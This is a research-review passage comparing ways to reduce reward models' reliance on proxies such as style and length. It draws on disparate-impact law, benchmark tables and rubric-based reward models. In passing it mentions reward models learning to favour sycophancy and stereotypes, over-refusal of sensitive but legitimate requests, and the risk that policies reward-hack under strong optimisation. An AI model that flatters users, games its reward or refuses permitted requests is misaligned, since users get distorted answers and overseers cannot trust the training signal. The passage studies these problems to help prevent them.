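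One serious side effect was that the reweighted model did much worse on sensitive-sounding requests that deserve an answer rather than a refusal. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could trace most of this decline to a small class of training pairs, which they confirmed by removing those pairs. A second set of weights, which treated the subjects separately, raised accuracy by 10.2 points when style favoured the worse answer and lowered it by only 5.6 when style favoured the better one, but it also lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

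The way developers test a correction affects how strong they will want it to be. Liu and colleagues evaluate *BiasReducer* both on the RM-Bench pairs where style favours the worse answer and on real human choices where style and preference conflict. These tests are good at exposing reliance on style. But a model that always preferred the plainer answer would get all of those RM-Bench pairs right, so they can't show whether a correction has gone too far. The test also needs to include the pairs where style favours the better answer.

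For corrected data to work as intended, the developer has to know how much reliance on a proxy is warranted and reduce it no further than that. Neither augmentation nor balancing identifies that level. Without it, the corrections in the trials helped most for jargon and vagueness, which the models had exaggerated, but did harm for lists, which they had not.

### Searching among equally accurate models

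When a worker challenges an algorithm in a disparate-impact case, training many models and comparing them can reveal a less discriminatory alternative. Emily Black and co-authors argue that companies should have a duty to search for such alternatives, because there are usually many models that predict about equally well but treat groups differently. Two models that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of cases.

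Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that an alternative model that looks fairer on the data used to find it may not be fairer on new data. A legal definition therefore can't rest on results from the first data set alone.

A developer could search in the same way for a reward model that is as accurate as the current one but relies less on style. This is worthwhile only if equally accurate models differ enough. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested many public reward models, and these four show how much they can differ:

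| Reward model | RewardBench | Style favours better answer | Styles match | Style favours worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |

The first three models score almost the same on RewardBench, but their accuracy differs by 28 points when style favours the worse answer. Much of that difference arises because the third model judges content better, which is a good reason to choose it but not quite what the search is for. The first and last models make a cleaner comparison because they are equally accurate when styles match. The last model's implied style bonus is half as large, 0.36 against 0.71.

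The last model also scores four points lower on RewardBench, so a developer who insisted on equal benchmark accuracy would have rejected it. That requirement can defeat its purpose if the benchmark itself rewards proxies. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a later version of the test, for surface features that predict which answers are correct. Length and formatting dominated the list in one part. Headings predicted the right answer in the part on factual accuracy, and even the part designed to have neutral labels was sensitive to length. Some of these features may be legitimate, such as a refusal in the part on safety, but a model that ignored the rest would lose points. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant, so it is a better place to require equal accuracy.

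A search for alternative models is likely to be worthwhile only if it covers models with different training data or different underlying language models. The easiest way to produce alternatives is to retrain the same model with different random starting points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did this five times, and accuracy when style favoured the worse answer had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. With that spread, the best of five such models would be about 1.4 points better than average, and the best of 100 about 3 points. Reweighting the data raised accuracy by 14.2 points.

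Developers can also build an alternative model rather than find one. When Fein and colleagues applied null-space projection to AllenAI-Llama-8B, its accuracy with wordy correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy with concise ones stayed at about 81%. This would be strong evidence of a less discriminatory alternative in a lawsuit, but it isn't enough for a reward model, because in Lamparth and colleagues' chat test the same correction made the answers this model selected slightly worse.

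The candidate reward models must therefore differ in how much they rely on the proxy, the accuracy test must not itself reward the proxy, and the difference in reliance must persist once a policy trains on the scores. The evidence supports the first condition for models from different sources, casts doubt on the second, and is mostly missing for the third.

### Stating which features may count

Employment law has another way of limiting proxies, which is to require that each criterion be related to the job. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, build reward models that make such a rule possible. They had an AI model turn the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. For their experiments they used 89 of these. A language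 model scores each answer on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = β₁ × item 1 + β₂ × item 2 + …

The weights come from fitting the sum to rankings by a language model given the constitution. Unlike in an ordinary reward model, only the listed items can affect the score directly, and anyone can read the weights.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS, the other two models tested. Gaebler and colleagues then trained policies with a penalty on sycophancy and asked them to rate texts that the user claimed to like or dislike. The ratings followed the user's opinion less as the penalty increased, including for a type of text that was not in the training.

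They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours can't have a negative weight and undesirable ones can't have a positive weight. If the rankings favour sycophancy, its weight stops at zero. This version predicts the rankings somewhat less accurately, but predicting them is the wrong goal when the labels are biased. As Gaebler and colleagues note, citing Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, a feature that improves predictions of a biased label can make predictions of the real outcome worse. Agreement is one such feature if raters choose it because they enjoy it.

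In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues had policies recommend one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people with male or female names. They flipped a share of the preference labels to favour the stereotype. With ordinary reward models, the policies' job recommendations became more stereotyped as that share grew, and so did their film recommendations, which the flipped labels had not covered. With the rubric, both kinds of recommendation changed little, even without constraints. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by sex but none for which sex a job suits, so the reward model had no easy way to learn the stereotype.

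That bias was planted, and planted biases are easier to remove. The researchers knew that the flipped labels contained no information about good recommendations, so ignoring them discarded nothing useful. The sycophancy in Gemma's rankings and the style biases in the Skywork data were not planted, and in both cases the unwanted preference is mixed with useful evidence.

A rubric falls short of the legal standard in that it lacks evidence that each item predicts good work. Duke Power lacked the same evidence for its diploma rule. The constitution states what Anthropic wants, which shows whether a weight should be positive or negative, but not how large it should be. A constrained model could still give thoroughness twice its optimal weight.

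Proxies can also re-enter the reward through the item scores. Like Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, a language model that scores 89 items may let its overall impression of a long or confident answer affect every rating. The weighted sum would then reward length even though length is not a listed item. In principle, a developer can easily check for this by padding an answer and seeing which item scores change.

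The trials also applied only weak optimisation. Gaebler and colleagues used the reward to choose the best of a fixed set of answers and then trained the policy to imitate the chosen ones, so the policy could not search for answers that exploit the rubric. They acknowledge that stronger optimisation might lead to reward hacking, and that any behaviour missing from the rubric could become the next proxy. A rule about which features may count, borrowed from law, can therefore expose and block a known bias in a reward model, but its effect under full reinforcement learning is still unknown.
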